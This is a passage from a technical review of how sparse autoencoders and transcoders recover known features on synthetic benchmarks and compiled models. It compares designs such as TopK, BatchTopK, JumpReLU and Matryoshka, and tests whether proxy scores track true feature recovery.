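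This hardly matters for synthetic features that are active less than 1% of the time, because their average activation is close to zero. It matters for compiled models because their variables often have few values, one of which is always present. To correct for it, a researcher can either fix the decoder bias at zero or subtract each variable's average direction from its planted directions before computing cosines. For the second method, the researcher needs the program to know which directions belong to the same variable. A variable with three values whose directions are 120 degrees apart needs no correction, because those directions already average to zero.

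### From two features per dimension to 32

The first results on synthetic data were encouraging. Conjecture generated activations from twice as many random features as there were dimensions, with some features more common than others and some tending to occur together. An autoencoder found the features behind these activations. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it plausible that the autoencoder would reconstruct the activations well without finding the features. Recovery was good across almost a tenfold range of L1 coefficients, and dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary still recovered nearly all the features.

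When the L1 coefficient was too low, however, reconstruction was good but recovery was poor, so researchers can't choose the coefficient by reconstruction error alone. For cases where the true features are unknown, Conjecture proposed training dictionaries of different sizes and computing the MMCS between them, reasoning that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. But if the training objective favours composed latents, two dictionaries can both be wrong and still agree closely, because they have learned the same combinations.

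*Sanity Checks* argues that two features per dimension makes recovery too easy. Its own test has 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, of which 20 are active on average, with strengths that vary moderately around 1. The researchers gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which are the correct values and would be unknown for a language model. They compared TopK with three other designs:

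- BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs.
- JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka also trains smaller dictionaries, made of the first latents in the full one, to reconstruct the input on their own.

In the first setting, every feature had a 0.625% probability of being active. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK matched only three with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9%. In the second setting, the probabilities ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

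TopK's success in the first setting shows that the activations contain enough information to identify the features. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they don't test this explanation. On a language model, frozen random baselines were as competitive for TopK as for the other designs, so the researchers concluded that TopK's advantage came from the simplified setup.

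This test is difficult for any simple encoder. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in magnitude, so 20 active features of strength 1 typically cause a false reading of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$ in magnitude on each inactive feature. If the encoder reads along the true directions, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features will read above 1 by chance, twice the number of active features. A trained encoder may do better, but in this setting an autoencoder can have every direction right and still often activate the wrong latents.

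### Hierarchy and correlation

The features in both settings of *Sanity Checks* are independent. SynthSAEBench, the benchmark that Chanin used to audit the proxy scores, adds dependencies between features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of its features in 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of any parent is active at a time. A parent might stand for "dog" and its children for breeds. Weak correlations also link features outside this hierarchy. The features' base frequencies range from 0.05% to 40%.

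Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five autoencoder designs with 4,096 latents each, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five seeds per value. They used fewer latents than there were features because they expect the same to be true of any autoencoder trained on a language model. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best F1 and MCC despite poor reconstruction, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, which learn from labelled examples, averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A linear classifier can therefore read these features from the activations almost perfectly, so missing information doesn't explain most of the autoencoders' shortfall.

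Autoencoders that replace the encoder with matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor F1 and MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 with the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more and the other designs explained less variance. Matching pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that it learned to exploit the overlap between features instead of learning the features themselves.

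This result complicates the case for better encoders. Google DeepMind got its gains by applying gradient pursuit to dictionaries already trained with an ordinary encoder, whereas SynthSAEBench used matching pursuit during training, where it could shape the dictionary. The true-dictionary control avoids this risk because its decoder is fixed to the columns of $W$ and can't adapt to the search algorithm.

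Even scores based on true features can move in opposite directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made active features vary more in strength, MCC rose and F1 fell for every design. Strong activations make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision.

*Sanity Checks* also ran its four designs on SynthSAEBench. At an L0 of 20, the results were as follows.

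| Design | Explained variance | MMCS |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Explained variance ranks the four designs correctly here but greatly understates the differences between them. Reconstruction can therefore give some guidance when the designs are similar and L0 is fixed. Matryoshka ranks last here, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked it first on MCC. The two studies used different scores and may have used different training settings, so it isn't clear which of these changed its rank. A claim that one design recovers features best needs to hold across several scores and settings before it guides the choice for a compiled model.

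### Which proxy scores track recovery

Synthetic data can also show whether the proxy scores that researchers use on language models agree with scores based on true features. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven L0 values, and measured the correlation between each proxy's ranking of the autoencoders and their rankings by MCC and F1, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed rankings.

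Three proxies could be tested. Sparse probing trains a classifier for a concept on a few of the autoencoder's latents. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents that matter most to a probe for one concept and checks whether probes for related concepts still work. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on data in which two concepts always occur together, then measures how much of the resulting bias disappears when the latents linked to the unwanted concept are deleted.

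| Proxy | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | −0.64 | −0.42 |

The sparse probing figures are for single features common enough for the autoencoder to have learned them. With only 35 autoencoders of five designs, small differences between these correlations mean little. The changes of sign are harder to dismiss. SCR is a fair guide to recovery when few latents are deleted, but it becomes misleading as more are deleted.

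Two of Chanin's controls would also be useful on a compiled model. The first tests a proxy on features too rare for the autoencoder to be expected to learn, where the proxy's score shouldn't track the autoencoder's quality. TPP failed this test. With 100 latents deleted, its correlation with MCC was +0.75 on these features, compared with +0.46 on the ones the autoencoder should have learned. The second control is an oracle, an artificial autoencoder with the true directions and activations. Even with 10 latents deleted, the oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

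Sparse probing passed these checks, but while it can identify a poor autoencoder, it can't distinguish a fair one from a good one. With 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99 on single features, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin couldn't test two other proxies this way. In automated interpretation, a language model describes each latent in words, but synthetic features have no meaning to describe. RAVEL tests causal editing by changing latents and measuring how a model's answers change, but no model produces answers from synthetic activations.

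### Neurons as known features

The neurons in *Sparse Transformer* belong to a working language model, and at most eight per layer are active at once. The transcoder, which works from the layer's input, recovered their output vectors better than the autoencoder did. *Sparse Transformer* repeats this comparison with three seeds in each of several settings, and the table gives the MMCS.

| Setting | Autoencoder | Transcoder |
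|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active latents | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, 8 active latents | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK, 16 active latents | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active latents | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active latents | 0.365 | 0.559 |

The paper describes the transcoder's task as harder than the autoencoder's, because the autoencoder is given the vector it has to produce. It attributes the transcoder's advantage to its objective, which requires reproducing the layer's behaviour and so rules out dictionaries that only happen to fit the layer's outputs.

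A simpler reason may be that a transcoder with eight active latents can copy the layer's own weights and reach zero error. The autoencoder sees only the sum of the eight vectors, and its encoder has to work out which neurons produced it. Both can represent the correct decoder, but perhaps only the transcoder can represent the correct encoder. The paper reports that the gap persists when the number of active latents differs from the number of active neurons in the layer. This only partly answers the objection, because a transcoder with four active latents could still capture the layer's four largest contributions by copying its weights.

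The MMCS averages over all neurons equally, so it also doesn't show which ones the autoencoder missed. Reconstruction error gives more weight to neurons that are often active. If the autoencoder recovered the common neurons and missed the rare ones, as in the second setting of *Sanity Checks*, it could have a low MMCS and still reconstruct the output well. Plotting each neuron's best cosine against how often the neuron is active would show whether this happened.

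A transcoder trained on the first MLP layer of the compiled `frac_prevs` model could separate `tokens:x` from `is_x`, while training an autoencoder on the residual stream does little to encourage that separation. Each transcoder latent has separate input and output directions, so it could learn `tokens:x` as an input and `is_x` as an output. A transcoder couldn't do the same for the program's attention layer, because it processes one position at a time and the attention head combines several positions.

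### Causal tests of matched latents

MMCS and MCC measure only the decoder, but the encoder determines when a latent is active. Shuffling the decoder columns of a perfect autoencoder gives each latent another latent's direction. Both scores stay at 1 because the set of directions is the same, but the latents now fire for the wrong features. Chanin included a shuffled autoencoder like this among the controls.

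An unreviewed experiment posted on a forum suggests that milder versions of this fault occur in trained autoencoders. The author trained L1 and TopK autoencoders on the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, then deleted or strengthened individual latents to test their effects. In a weak configuration, 17 of 22 features had a latent that matched by cosine but never fired when the feature was present alone. One of these matches had a cosine of 0.92. In the best configuration, two of the 22 features had such a latent. The exact rates deserve little weight until someone repeats the experiment, particularly because the author chose the weak configuration to perform badly. Measuring F1 alongside cosine similarity would catch the fault without deleting or strengthening latents.

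The opposite mismatch can happen too. Take the five-valued variable whose latents have a cosine of only 0.89 with the planted directions, because the decoder bias holds the average $m$. If a researcher switches off the latent for value $i$ and switches on the one for value $j$, the reconstruction changes from $p_i$ to

$$m + (p_j - m) = p_j,$$

which is exactly the right edit. These latents fail a cosine threshold of 0.9 but pass an interchange intervention perfectly. Deleting a latent without replacing it leaves $m$, a mixture of all five values that the program never produces. Swaps are therefore a better test than deletions for categorical variables.

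Causal tests need a chance baseline as well, because swaps between inputs that share a variable's value can inflate the score. If a quarter of the letters are "x", two random strings have the same value of `is_x` at the last letter 62.5% of the time, and an edit that does nothing would pass on all of these pairs. The researcher should therefore score only pairs whose values differ.

### Applying these lessons to compiled models

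The warning about reconstruction applies even more strongly to compiled models, because a small program produces few enough activations for an autoencoder to memorise them. The oracle control also applies. Before scoring any trained autoencoder, a researcher can score one with the columns of $W$ as its decoder and the program's true values as its activations. If this oracle doesn't get the top score, the metric or the answer key is at fault. For example, mean F1 could fall below 1 because two variables share a direction and the metric has matched a latent to the wrong one.

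Numerical thresholds and rankings of designs are less likely to transfer. In SynthSAEBench, a feature's cosine with its most similar neighbour averages about 0.15, whereas eight directions in six dimensions can't all have pairwise cosines below 0.22. Common values are also much more frequent in a compiled program. Each position in `frac_prevs` is active at a fifth of all letters, so SAEs may not neglect rare features there as they do in *Sanity Checks*. Synthetic benchmarks make some features likely to occur together, but they don't normally contain exact duplicates like the compiled program's `is_x` and `tokens:x`.

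Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's autoencoders had a quarter as many latents as there were features, which encourages latents to mix features. They see this as part of the problem that a better design should solve. With a compiled model, a researcher knows the number of planted variables, and can train one dictionary with enough latents for all of them and another with too few, then check whether the mixtures disappear in the larger one.

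The larger difference is still that no network uses synthetic features. For a faithful compressed model, the program gives the right answer after any change to a planted variable, so a researcher could audit causal editing scores such as RAVEL's, as Chanin audited sparse probing. The researcher would train a few dozen autoencoders of varying quality and compare how the score ranks them with how often their edits match the program's answers.
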